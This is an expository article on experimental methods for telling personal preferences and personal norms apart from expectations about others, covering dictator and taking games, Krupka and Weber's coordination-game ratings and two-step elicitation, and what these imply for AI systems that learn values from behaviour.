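# Telling personal preferences from expectations about others: experimental methods and their use in AI value learning

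## Preferences, personal norms and expectations about others

People's choices reflect what they want, what they believe other people do, and what they believe other people approve of. Economists, psychologists and philosophers who study social norms, a group's informal rules, have developed methods for telling these influences apart, many in the past two decades. These methods are useful to anyone trying to infer people's values from their behavior, such as a government studying why few mothers take paid work or an aid agency trying to end child marriage. They are also useful for AI systems that infer what people want from their choices.

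Suppose an experimenter gives a woman $10 and lets her share any part of it with a stranger she will never meet. She gives the stranger $5. She may have a *personal preference* for equal outcomes. A personal preference is how she ranks the available outcomes or actions, apart from what others do or approve of. She may believe that sharing is right, whether or not she enjoys it (a *personal norm*, also called a personal normative belief). She may believe that most people in her position share (an *empirical expectation*) and want to do the same. Or she may believe that other people think she ought to share (a *normative expectation*) and want to avoid their disapproval.

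The first of these motives includes several distinct ones. *A taste for fairness* (Bicchieri, 2005) distinguishes the pure altruist, who cares only about what the other person gets, the benevolent person, who cares about both shares, and the person who dislikes inequality itself. A pure altruist would give away all $10, so the even split counts against pure altruism but not against the other motives.

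A personal norm is a first-order belief about what is right, while a normative expectation is a second-order belief about what other people believe is right. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) illustrates the difference with child marriage. A father may marry off his daughter early because he thinks girls must be chaste, or because he thinks his neighbours think so. The neighbours matter because they belong to his *reference group*, the people whose behaviour and approval count for him in this decision. People's own attitudes can differ widely from their guesses about others. In a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, every landlord said he would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would.

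The $10 task is the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money with another, who has no say. Researchers like it because it removes bargaining. The recipient cannot reject the offer or reciprocate later, so fear of refusal cannot explain a gift. In most of the experiments that Bicchieri reviews, the most common choice is to keep everything, although the average gift is about 20% of the money. When even the experimenter cannot tell who gave what, 64% give nothing.

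Bicchieri also asked 126 students at Carnegie Mellon University about an imaginary $10 division. About 68% named 5–5 as the fair split, yet 56% expected 10–0 to be the most common. She then let the students veto divisions between two strangers, at no cost to themselves. Students' beliefs about which division was common predicted whether they used the veto, but their beliefs about which was fair did not. These hypothetical answers from one campus carry limited weight, but they show why a researcher who asks people only what is fair may miss the belief that predicts their choices.

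### When a rule is a social norm

The most widely used account of how these pieces fit together comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she considers a rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. The situation must be one in which people's interests conflict although they could all gain by cooperating. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who each meet two conditions:

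1. Contingency: the person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow *R* in such situations, provided that (a) she believes enough of *P* follow it, and (b) she believes enough of *P* expect her to follow it. For some people (b) is too weak, and they need a stronger version (b′): the others also prefer her to comply and may reward or punish her.

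A *conditional preference* is a preference for following a rule only if one holds certain expectations about others. The test is whether someone who shares would still want to if she came to believe that others had stopped sharing, or no longer expected her to share. If she would, her preference is not conditional. She need not have thought about this before, since Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may surface only when something upsets them. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, to be judged by its predictions, and does not claim that people deliberate in these steps.

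Under this definition, a norm can exist without being followed. A population follows the norm only when enough of these conditional followers hold the required expectations. The members of a group may all be willing to share if they think the others do, yet all keep the money because they lack that expectation. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described another case among the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. They acknowledged a norm of reciprocity but avoided the situations in which it applied, so an observer who counted returned favours would not have detected it.

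People who hold the relevant expectations may comply with a norm for different reasons. Bicchieri lists fear of sanctions, the wish to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as legitimate. Only the third still motivates compliance when nobody can see the act or feel its effect, so private conduct alone cannot show that a person has no regard for a norm.

Other collective practices look the same from outside. Bicchieri and colleagues sort them by what keeps people doing them:

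| Practice | What sustains it | Would a person go on if others stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Habit or teaching, often after the original reason has gone | Usually, until she sees a better alternative |
| Shared moral rule | Each person's own view of what is right | Yes |
| Convention, such as driving on the right | The expectation that others do it | No: she would risk a crash |
| Social norm | The expectation that others do it and think she should | No |

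Following a convention serves a person's immediate interest. A driver keeps to the right because other drivers do, and needs no further pressure. Following a norm of sharing means giving something up, so knowing that others share may only tempt a person to keep the money. Her belief that others expect her to share must be part of what motivates her. The cause of a practice also affects how to change it. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that if poverty drives child marriage, incentives have to change, but if a social norm drives it, families in the reference group have to change together, because no family will abandon the practice while it expects the others to continue.

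The distinction between moral rules and social norms is the weakest part of the scheme. Bicchieri holds that a moral rule demands unconditional commitment, but concedes in a note that people surrounded by daily violence may come to accept killing. The two may therefore differ only in how much a person's expectations about others must change before that person stops following the rule.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) provides evidence on how common conditional preferences are. Online participants moved a circle across a screen and were told that the rule was to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them roughly half their earnings, and jumping the light hurt no one. In one version, 159 people chose what to do for each of five levels of compliance by others. A fifth waited at every level, 34% never waited, 31% waited only once enough others did, and the remaining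 15% showed no consistent pattern. The split was similar when the five levels described how many others disapproved of rule-breaking. So conditional preferences are common, but only a minority of participants in this task showed them. However, an arbitrary instruction from an experimenter is a weak substitute for a norm that a community has long held.

### Compliance as a source of satisfaction

Many economists model the matter differently. For Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a norm is a group's shared perception of how appropriate each available action is, and people get utility from acting appropriately just as they do from money:

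*u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)*

Here *π(a)* is the money that action *a* brings, *V* is the value the person puts on that money, *N(a)* is the action's social appropriateness on a scale from −1 to 1, and *γ* is how much she cares about appropriateness. Suppose she values each dollar equally, and the group rates an even split at 1 and keeping everything at −1. She prefers the even split if 2*γ* exceeds the $5 it costs her. Because *N* depends on the action rather than the outcome, people can behave differently in two situations with identical payoffs. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov note that several other economists also explain generosity by an intrinsic desire to follow shared norms.

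This view differs from Bicchieri's in the role it gives to empirical expectations. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, observe that researchers who include such expectations in the definition of a norm usually treat compliance as the result of a conditional preference, and do not assume that complying is satisfying in itself. Suppose our dictator learns that everyone agrees one should share but hardly anyone does. On Bicchieri's account, condition (a) then fails, and a conditional follower keeps the money. Krupka and Weber's equation has no term for what others do, so she continues to share as long as *N* does not change.

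In a further experiment with 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that watching others break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate, although following it seemed as appropriate as before. Information about others' behaviour can therefore change the perceived norm. If it does, a drop in sharing would fit both accounts, unless the researcher measured appropriateness again after giving the information.

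Other theorists propose reputation models, in which people give so that observers will think they are generous (reviewed by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020, in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*). Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, rejects the assumption, shared by Bicchieri's theory and others like it, that norms can be defined by individuals' attitudes and preferences. If he is right, measuring those attitudes could still help predict what people do, but it would not show what the norm is.

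### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Even when people's choices show that they take others' welfare into account, one reason to ask about their motives is that the motive determines which intervention will work. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, give the example of women's employment. In their model, a woman divides her time between paid work and her child, and her satisfaction depends on what she can buy, her time at home and her peers' approval. She may work less than a man because employers pay her less, because she values time with her child more, or because her peers condemn mothers who work long hours, and the statistics are the same in each case.

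Shortly before reunification, over 90% of East German women were in the labour force, against at most 60% in West Germany, and a gap persists. Many observers attribute it to more egalitarian norms in the East, but the East also inherited a dense network of nurseries and employers with long experience of mothers as workers. Without a measure of the norm, a minister cannot know whether to build nurseries, impose hiring quotas or try to change attitudes towards working mothers.

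In the dictator game the problem takes an exact form. Let *x* be the gift out of $10, up to $5. In the best-known model of inequality aversion, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a giver who ends up ahead has utility

*(10 − x) − β(10 − 2x)*,

where *β* measures her dislike of being ahead. In Bicchieri's model a person facing a norm of equal division has utility

*(10 − x) − k(5 − x)*,

where *k* measures her sensitivity to the norm. Since 10 − 2*x* is twice 5 − *x*, the two expressions are identical whenever *k* = 2*β*. A woman with *β* = 0.6 who hates inequality and a woman with *k* = 1.2 who heeds the norm both give exactly $5, and they would do so however often they played and whatever the sum. More data of the same sort would not help. The two women part only when the expectations behind the norm disappear, because then the second term drops out for one of them and stays for the other.

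Researchers therefore have to change the conditions, for example by varying whether participants can see each other. Bruno Frey and Iris Bohnet gave people 13 Swiss francs to divide. The average gift was 3.38 francs when the partners were strangers and 6.25 francs when they sat face to face in silence. This large effect is ambiguous because seeing someone's face can arouse sympathy as well as fear of disapproval.

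Researchers can also vary the options. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang offered dictators either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 each, and 74% chose the even split. In a second version, the other person's payoff was hidden and equally likely to be $1 or $5, and the dictator could look at no cost. In this version, 56% took the $6 without looking. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, choosing the even split requires *β* above 0.2, and taking the $6 without looking requires *β* below 0.2. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so a fixed dislike of inequality cannot account for both results.

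Bicchieri admits that her own model leads to the same contradiction if the norm stays fixed. She argues that people who avoid looking no longer see the norm as applying to them. Some evidence supports this. In the open version, all the receivers called the even split the appropriate choice, and in a related experiment with uncertain payoffs, all the receivers expected the choice that was worst for them. But her explanation depends on what the dictators believed, and this evidence covers only the receivers' beliefs.

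Bicchieri proposes a third design for people who cooperate when they expect others to. The player learns that her partner will have to do the opposite of whatever she does, so she must either exploit her partner or be exploited. If she cooperates out of benevolence, she should still cooperate and accept the loss, provided it is small. If she cooperates only because a norm of mutual cooperation is in force, she has no reason to cooperate here, since mutual cooperation is no longer possible.

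The inference therefore involves three questions, which researchers address with different designs. They study what a person wants by letting her choose in private or leave the situation, to minimise the influence of an audience. They study what she thinks is right by asking her directly or having her judge a short hypothetical case. They study what she thinks others do and expect by paying her for correctly guessing other people's conduct or opinions, or for matching the most common rating in a coordination game. None of these measures establishes that a belief caused her behaviour. Görges and Nosenzo point out that this requires an external change in the norm and a test of whether her behaviour changes with it.

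## Measuring a shared norm with a coordination game

Krupka and Weber introduced the most widely used method for measuring social norms, according to Charness and colleagues. One group rates how appropriate each possible action is, and raters earn money by giving the same answer as most of the others. A second group faces the real decision, and the researcher checks whether the ratings predict that group's choices.

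### The procedure

*Coordination-game elicitation* takes six steps:

1. Describe a situation in which one person, "Individual A", has to choose, and list every action open to A. If money is involved, state next to each action how much each person would end up with.
2. Explain the question. Krupka and Weber defined socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is the correct or ethical thing to do. They added that an inappropriate choice might make someone angry at A.
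3. Work through a practice case. In theirs, A notices a wallet that someone has left in a coffee shop, and can take it, leave it, ask whether it belongs to anyone nearby or give it to the manager.
4. Ask for a rating of every action: very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
5. At the end, draw one situation and one of its actions at random. Pay a bonus to each rater whose answer for that action was the most common one in the session.
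6. Score the four answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them across raters. The average is the action's *appropriateness rating*, the *N(a)* of Krupka and Weber's equation.

Among 107 raters, 3% called giving away $4 out of $10 very inappropriate, 30% somewhat inappropriate, 61% somewhat appropriate and 7% very appropriate. The action's rating is therefore (0.03 × −1) + (0.30 × −1/3) + (0.61 × 1/3) + (0.07 × 1), or 0.14.

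An average close to zero can also reflect disagreement among raters. Giving away all $10 has almost the same average rating, 0.18, but 43% of raters called it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber suggest that some raters may regard it as too generous. The spread of answers is therefore worth checking along with the average, because a wide spread may mean that the group has no agreed norm for that action.

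### Why the payment favours the shared view

The raters are playing a pure matching game, in which everyone wins by giving the same answer, whichever answer it is. If all the raters called handing the wallet to the manager very inappropriate, they would all qualify for the bonus, but nobody expects the others to say that. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve these games by looking for a *focal point*, an answer that stands out to everyone because of shared culture or experience. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later confirmed this in experiments. Krupka and Weber assume that when the question is about appropriateness, the group's norm makes one answer stand out.

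A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 can win the bonus with that answer only if most others give it too. She does better to report what she expects them to say. In this case, 82% of the raters called keeping everything very inappropriate. A flat-fee survey would give her no such reason to set her own opinion aside.

However, the financial incentive is small. In the Pittsburgh sessions the bonus was $5, and the experimenters drew one of five situations and then one of its actions. Any one answer about an eleven-action game therefore had a 1 in 55 chance of counting, so a rater who insisted on her own opinion for that answer gave up about 9 cents on average. The wording may influence raters as much as the money does, because it defines appropriate behaviour by what most people agree on. König-Kersting (2025) found in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* that ratings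 stay the same when the instructions give the payment more or less prominence, which would fit this explanation.

But the original wording also asks raters to answer truthfully, from their own opinions of what is socially appropriate, even though it pays them for matching other people. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, point out that this mismatch could confuse raters. A researcher who wants to measure the shared view would do better to tell raters explicitly to guess the most common answer.

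Krupka and Weber deliberately left out a neutral category because it would have created a second focal point. Raters who were unsure what the others thought could have chosen the midpoint without considering the norm. Krupka and Weber used four categories because fewer would blur differences of degree and more would make matching harder. Without a neutral category, however, a rater who considers an action neither right nor wrong has to rate it as one or the other.

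They also had different people do the rating and the choosing. A person who has just kept $10 has a motive to rate keeping it leniently, and a person who has just rated eleven actions for appropriateness may choose more generously as a result. In either case, the ratings would match the choices even if the norm had no influence on an ordinary decision. With separate groups, the researcher can also fix the predictions before anyone chooses. Charness and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether playing the game alters people's ratings.

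### Giving and taking with the same payoffs

To test the method, Krupka and Weber needed two situations with different norms but the same payoffs. The first, the giving game, is the ordinary $10 dictator game, played in whole dollars. In the second, the taking game, which they call the "bully" game, both players start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both games have the same eleven possible outcomes, so a person who cares only about how much each player ends up with should choose the same outcome in both.

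The raters were 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Of these, 107 rated the giving game and 92 rated the taking game. Nobody rated both, so no one could judge one game by comparing it with the other.

| Final amounts (dictator, other) | Action in giving game | Rating | Action in taking game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
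| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave as is | 0.93 |
| $4, $6 | Give $6 | 0.57 | Give $1 | 0.48 |
| $3, $7 | Give $7 | 0.42 | Give $2 | 0.31 |
| $2, $8 | Give $8 | 0.32 | Give $3 | 0.20 |
| $1, $9 | Give $9 | 0.22 | Give $4 | 0.10 |
| $0, $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

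Raters in both games judge the equal split most appropriate and keeping everything least appropriate. The games differ in how raters judge the actions in between, so a norm defined only by the best action would miss the difference. Ending up with $6 is mildly appropriate for a dictator who gave $4 and mildly inappropriate for one who took $1. The difference is clear for every outcome from $9 to $6 and borderline for keeping all $10. Across the five outcomes that favour the dictator, taking is rated 0.19 lower than giving on average. Huffman and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.22 in an American sample in January 2024.

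Krupka and Weber derived two predictions from these ratings. The first was that more people would split equally in the taking game than in the giving game. Keeping $6 instead of splitting equally lowers the appropriateness rating by 0.73 points in the giving game (0.87 − 0.14) and by 1.02 in the taking game (0.93 + 0.09), and every other selfish outcome is also rated further below the equal split in the taking game. The second prediction was that among people who kept more than half, a larger share would keep everything in the taking game. Keeping $10 instead of $8 lowers the rating by 0.36 points in the giving game but only 0.23 in the taking game, because taking $3 is already rated so low that taking $5 is not rated much lower.

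The choosers were 106 students who stayed after lectures at Carnegie Mellon University. Each acted as a dictator paired with another student and had two envelopes, one for herself and one for the other person. In the giving game, her envelope held ten $1 bills and the other was empty, while in the taking game each held five. She went into the hallway alone, moved bills between the envelopes as she liked, and dropped the other person's envelope into a sealed box, so neither the experimenters nor the recipient could tell who had left what.

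Among participants who left the other person at most half, 8 of 48 (17%) split equally in the giving game, compared with 18 of 49 (37%) in the taking game. This difference is large given that both games offer the same payoffs, and it supports the first prediction.

Support for the second is weaker. Of the dictators who kept more than half, 16 of 40 (40%) kept everything in the giving game and 16 of 31 (52%) in the taking game. Krupka and Weber report this difference as statistically significant in a regression that controls for class size, but in a plain comparison of the two percentages, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The percentages differ because fewer dictators left the other person between $1 and $4 in the taking game (15 of 54) than in the giving game (24 of 52), while the number who kept everything stayed the same.

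Other researchers have not always found that people are more generous when they take than when they give. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, list five studies that did not find this effect, and they did not find it either. Small samples probably explain the disagreement. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators leave the other player about 35.5% of the money in taking games and give 27.5% in giving games. That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A study would need more than 200 people in each game to have a good chance of detecting it, and Krupka and Weber had about 50. So the effect is probably real, but smaller than the jump from 17% to 37% suggests.

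### From ratings to choices

The ratings predict the direction of the change. To predict its size, Krupka and Weber had to estimate how much people care about appropriateness compared with money. They simplified their utility equation by assuming that every dollar is worth the same to the dictator:

*u(a) = m × π(a) + γ × N(a)*

Here *m* is the money weight, applied to the dictator's payoff, and *γ* is the *norm weight*, an estimate of how much the rating influences choice.

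Taken literally, the equation implies that everyone with the same weights picks the same action. Real choices vary, so the estimate also needs a rule that allows for variation. Krupka and Weber used a *conditional logit*, a statistical model in which a person is more likely to choose an action the higher its utility, but never certain to. The probability of choosing action *a* is

*P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b))*,

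where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all eleven actions *b*. One useful consequence is that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their utilities. The researcher enters the money and the rating for each action, together with the action each person chose, and a computer finds the values of *m* and *γ* that make the observed choices most probable. For the 106 dictators, these were 0.656 for money and 1.858 for the norm.

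With these weights, anyone can work out how the two games differ for a dictator torn between keeping $10 and splitting equally. In the giving game the utilities are:

- keeping $10: (0.656 × 10) + (1.858 × −0.80) = 5.07
- splitting equally: (0.656 × 5) + (1.858 × 0.87) = 4.90

The odds of keeping over splitting are exp(5.07 − 4.90), or 1.19, so keeping is slightly more likely. In the taking game the money terms stay the same and the ratings change:

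- keeping $10: (0.656 × 10) + (1.858 × −0.90) = 4.89
- splitting equally: (0.656 × 5) + (1.858 × 0.93) = 5.01

Now the odds are exp(4.89 − 5.01), or 0.89, and splitting is slightly more likely.

The two weights also give the norm a dollar value. Moving from the least appropriate action (−1) to the most appropriate (1) adds 2 × 1.858 = 3.716 to utility, and each dollar adds 0.656, so people would give up 3.716 / 0.656 = $5.66 to make that move. The gap in appropriateness between keeping everything and splitting equally is smaller than this full range. In the giving game it is 1.67 points, worth $4.73, which is slightly less than the $5 that an equal split costs the dictator. In the taking game it is 1.83 points, worth $5.18, which is slightly more than $5, so the predicted choice between the two switches from keeping everything to splitting equally.

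Applying the formula to all eleven actions shows how well the model fits. The percentages below cover all 106 dictators, including the nine who gave away more than half.

| Other person ends up with | Giving game: model | Giving game: choices | Taking game: model | Taking game: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
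| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts that equal splits become more common, intermediate choices become less common, and the share of dictators who leave nothing hardly changes. But it predicts that equal splits rise by only about 7 percentage points, when they actually rose by 18. One likely reason is that the model gives everyone the same two weights. If some dictators care a great deal about the norm and others not at all, choices will bunch at the equal split and at keeping everything, as they did in the taking game.

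The price of $5.66 describes an average dictator in a $10 game. When Krupka and Weber refitted the model to other researchers' data, they got $5.68 for a $10 game that dictators could leave, but only $2.67 for a $5 game. When they used the weights from their own experiment to predict choices in the $5 game, they predicted fairer choices than dictators made. Raters may use "very inappropriate" more lightly when less money is involved, or people may care less about the norm, and we can't tell which from the price alone. The scoring also adds two-thirds of a point, or $1.89, both for the step from "very" to "somewhat" inappropriate and for the step from "somewhat" inappropriate to "somewhat" appropriate, but the raters' answers don't establish that these steps matter equally.

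Krupka and Weber reject the objection that the ratings are only guesses about what dictators will do. They argue that the raters would then have had to expect nearly everyone to split equally, which is far from what happened. The ratings predict choices only in combination with the money term, since without it the prediction would be that no dictator keeps $10.

### What payoffs alone would suggest

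Suppose a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, records only the final amounts from both games. In the giving game, twice as many people kept everything as split equally (16 against 8). In the taking game, slightly more people split equally than kept everything (18 against 16). The simplest inference is that people in the giving game prefer $10 for themselves to an equal split, and that people in the taking game prefer the reverse.

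Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion does not help. Among those who left at most half, the learner would have to infer that 17% disliked being ahead enough to split equally (*β* above 0.5) in one game and 37% in the other. But the participants were all students at the same university, choosing among the same final amounts. The learner has mistaken a difference in the situation for a difference in taste, and it could infer different preferences again if the same choice were described another way.

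If the learner also has the appropriateness ratings, one pair of weights can account for the direction of change in both games. Krupka and Weber tested whether the norm weight was the same in both games by letting it differ between them. The estimated difference was 0.374, with a standard error of 0.326, so the data are consistent with a single norm weight, but also with a difference of about 1, which would be large relative to a weight of 1.858. Stable preferences are therefore a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that preferences were exactly the same in both games.

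The ratings also help explain a result from John List's version of a $5 dictator game, in which the dictator could take $1 from the other person instead of giving. If people cared only about payoffs, adding an option they don't use should not change how they rank the others. Yet far fewer people gave half when they could take $1, and not all of those who would otherwise have given half took it. Krupka and Weber's raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 in the ordinary game but −0.26 when the dictator could have taken money, so keeping all $5 seemed less shameful when there was a worse option.

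Unless researchers measure *N(a)* separately, they can choose values that fit almost any behaviour, and can easily explain such results after the fact by saying that the norm must have changed. For this reason, *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of theories in which the description of a choice affects its value, counts the measurement itself among Krupka and Weber's contributions.

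How people rate an action can depend on who or what performs it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the same procedure and scoring with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Half rated ways a person might divide £10 with a stranger, and half rated the same divisions made by a language model to which that person had delegated the task. The equal split rated highest in both cases, but eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal split, scored lower when the model made them. The largest gap was 0.21, for leaving the stranger £4. A value learner that acts on someone's behalf therefore cannot assume that ratings of human actions also apply to its own.

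### The rater's own view

The method records what raters expect others to answer, not what they themselves think is right. Because raters are paid to match others' answers, one who believes that keeping $10 is shameful and one who sees nothing wrong with it will both answer "very socially inappropriate" if they expect most others to. The answers therefore cannot show how many people in the group personally accept the norm.

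They also cannot show whether choosers follow their own judgement or other people's. If a dictator splits equally because she herself thinks it right, or because she dislikes inequality, the estimated norm weight will include her motive, since the equal split is also the action with the highest rating. Adding her personal norm to the equation requires measuring it separately.

Capraro and Vanzo had 567 people decide whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents, and varied only the verb describing the choice. When keeping the money was called "stealing", 29.5% gave it to the stranger, compared with 5% when giving it was called "boosting" the stranger. A separate group of 221 people rated how morally right or wrong each option was, and the deciders gave the money away more often when the verbs widened the gap between those ratings. The raters gave their own judgements and were not paid to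 match anyone else's. Personal judgements can therefore predict the effect of wording too, so shared ratings could predict choices in the giving and taking games even if the dictators were not responding to what others thought.

The two kinds of judgement will often coincide, as they probably do for dividing $10. They differ under *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others support it. Coordination-game ratings would then show a strong norm, accurately reflecting what people believe about one another. But a value learner that treated those ratings as a record of what people want would enforce a rule that most of the group would prefer to drop.

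## Asking for people's own view and then for their guess about others

To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to know both what people think is right and what they believe others think. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) measured both while studying how dictators in the dictator game react to information about other people's choices and opinions. In its method, *two-step elicitation*, researchers ask people for their own view of an action, then pay them for correctly guessing how many others approved of it.

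### Running the two steps

1. Describe the situation and the action, and tell people whose answers they will later have to guess. This fixes the reference group, which might be the other people in the room or the residents of a village.
2. Ask each person for her own view, and pay nothing for the answer. Bicchieri and Xiao asked whether the dictators should split the money approximately equally, and people answered yes or no.
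3. Ask each person to guess how many of the others said yes, and promise a bonus if her guess matches the count.
4. Count the yes answers, pay the bonuses, and compare the count with the guesses.

The number of yes answers shows how widely the group holds a personal norm. Each person's guess is her normative expectation, expressed as a number. In a set of lecture slides, Bicchieri (2016) recommends measuring empirical expectations in a similar way, by recording how people behave and then asking what they believe about that behaviour.

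Researchers can pay people for accurate guesses about others because they can check the guesses against the answers others gave. If 62 of 100 people said yes, the right answer is 62. Researchers have no similar way to check what a person sincerely thinks is right. Paying people to give the same answer as others would turn the question about their own view into a coordination game.

Without payment, people may not try very hard to guess what others think. Görges and Nosenzo point out that our own opinions come to mind more easily than other people's, so an unpaid respondent may simply repeat hers. She may also misreport others' views to excuse her own behavior. For example, someone who never wears a mask on the bus during a pandemic may say that others find this acceptable, although she knows they don't. If accurate guesses earn a bonus, either kind of answer could lose her money.

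Plaß, in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, tested whether a bonus for correct guesses makes people guess more accurately. In her experiment, 438 people in the United Kingdom divided £2.50 with a stranger. They rated how appropriate it was to give a "fair share" of 40% or 50%, and guessed the most common rating. When a correct guess earned 25p, 41% guessed correctly, compared with 28% when it earned nothing. The evidence is borderline, since the difference passes the usual threshold for statistical significance in the one-sided test Plaß used but would narrowly miss it in a two-sided test.

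A drawback of paying only for an exact match is that the guess doesn't show how unsure the person is. Someone who thinks that either 20 or 80 people said yes, but isn't sure which, does best to pick one of those numbers, because 50 would almost certainly lose.

Plaß found no clear sign that asking people about norms before they choose makes them more generous. When she asked beforehand, 78% gave a fair share, compared with 74% when she asked afterwards. But with about 110 people in each version, she could easily have missed a small effect, and she cites experiments with other games in which asking first did change behaviour.

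Field researchers often simplify the guess. For *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia*, researchers asked villagers how many out of ten people in their village thought that people should use a latrine because it was the right thing to do. They described each village by the proportion of respondents who answered eight or more. Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, since Bicchieri's definition requires only "enough" others, and people may differ in how many they consider enough.

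### Choosing the words and the scale

Researchers have asked what people "should" do, what is "appropriate" and what is "fair", and these words can produce different answers. Someone who says that a dictator should give half thinks that giving less is wrong, but someone who calls giving half appropriate may mean only that it is allowed, and may think that keeping everything is allowed too. If one of two people did most of the work, there is a case for both equal shares and shares in proportion to work. Charness and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" may lead people to think of the proportional rule even if they know that both could apply.

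Using the word "socially" in a question about people's own views causes a different problem. Huffman and colleagues asked 151 people for their personal evaluations of how socially appropriate each action was, but acknowledge that such answers cannot be separated from perceptions of other people's views. This is a good reason to leave the word out, as Plaß did by asking how appropriate people personally believed an action to be.

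A yes/no question is quick and easy to understand, but it misses differences of degree. In Plaß's experiment, at least nine in ten people called a fair share appropriate, and at least nine in ten expected most others to do so. A yes/no question would have shown almost no misperception. But on her four-point scale, 59% personally rated a fair share "very appropriate", while only 39% expected that to be the most common rating and 52% expected "somewhat appropriate". People knew the norm but underestimated how strongly others supported it.

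Plaß asked for the most common rating instead of a count because people may drop out of an online experiment, which makes the total uncertain. This gives the researcher less information, because someone who expects 51% of people to answer "very appropriate" and someone who expects 95% to do so will give the same guess.

### Reading the two answers together

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether people should answer work emails in the evening, and then asks them to guess how many of their colleagues said yes. Here are four invented results:

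| Pattern | Employees who say yes | Average guess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and recognised norm | 90 | 88 | Most support the rule and know that others do |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 20 | 75 | Most reject the rule but think that others support it |
| Open disagreement | 50 | 50 | Employees are divided and know it |
| No norm | 8 | 10 | Few support the rule, and few think that others do |

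A coordination game would produce similar ratings for the shared norm and for pluralistic ignorance. Only the employees' own views distinguish the two cases, with 90 answering yes under the shared norm and 20 under pluralistic ignorance.

Asking only for people's own views can be equally misleading. Nearly 90% of the young Saudi husbands whom Görges and Nosenzo discuss approved of women working outside the home, but a large majority underestimated other men's support. A survey of only their own views would not have explained the low rate of women's employment.

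The "no norm" result needs a further check, because an employee who says no may think either that people should leave emails until the morning or that people can decide for themselves. The researcher can tell which by also asking whether people should leave emails until the morning. If few say yes to that either, there is probably no norm, but if 85 say yes, there is a norm against evening emails.

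The average guess can also mislead, because an average of 50 may mean that everyone guessed about 50, or that half of the employees guessed 90 and the other half 10. In the second case, employees may be divided without knowing it, with each side believing it is the majority. The researcher should look at the individual guesses as well as their average.

*COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compares 4,609 respondents' own attitudes with their estimates of the majority's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Respondents averaged 2.74 on disclosing where one has been on holiday but put the majority at 2.19, on the other side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5. They averaged 2.88 on preventing short-time work, in which employers cut hours, and put the majority at 3.23, on the same side. Only the holiday result resembles pluralistic ignorance. On short-time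 work, respondents seem to have misjudged the strength of other people's attitudes but not their direction. Statistical significance does not distinguish these cases, because in a sample this large even a gap of 0.05 points was significant.

The two answers also don't establish that a social norm in Bicchieri's sense governs behaviour, since they leave out empirical expectations and conditional preferences. Approval and compliance can differ considerably. Nine in ten of Plaß's participants expected most others to call a fair share appropriate, but only about two-thirds expected others to give one, and 76% gave one.

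### When people hide their own view

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others. *The Social Desirability Atlas* describes it as a pervasive threat to survey and experimental data. Two-step elicitation is vulnerable to this bias because participants earn nothing for their first answer and so lose no money by answering falsely.

This bias can hide pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 employees think people should answer emails in the evening, but another 50 say yes because they fear that their manager will read the answers. The researcher counts 70 yes answers, sees an average guess of 75, and concludes that the company has a shared norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for robots that learn norms by asking people, since those who believe they are alone in rejecting a norm may not tell the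 robot.

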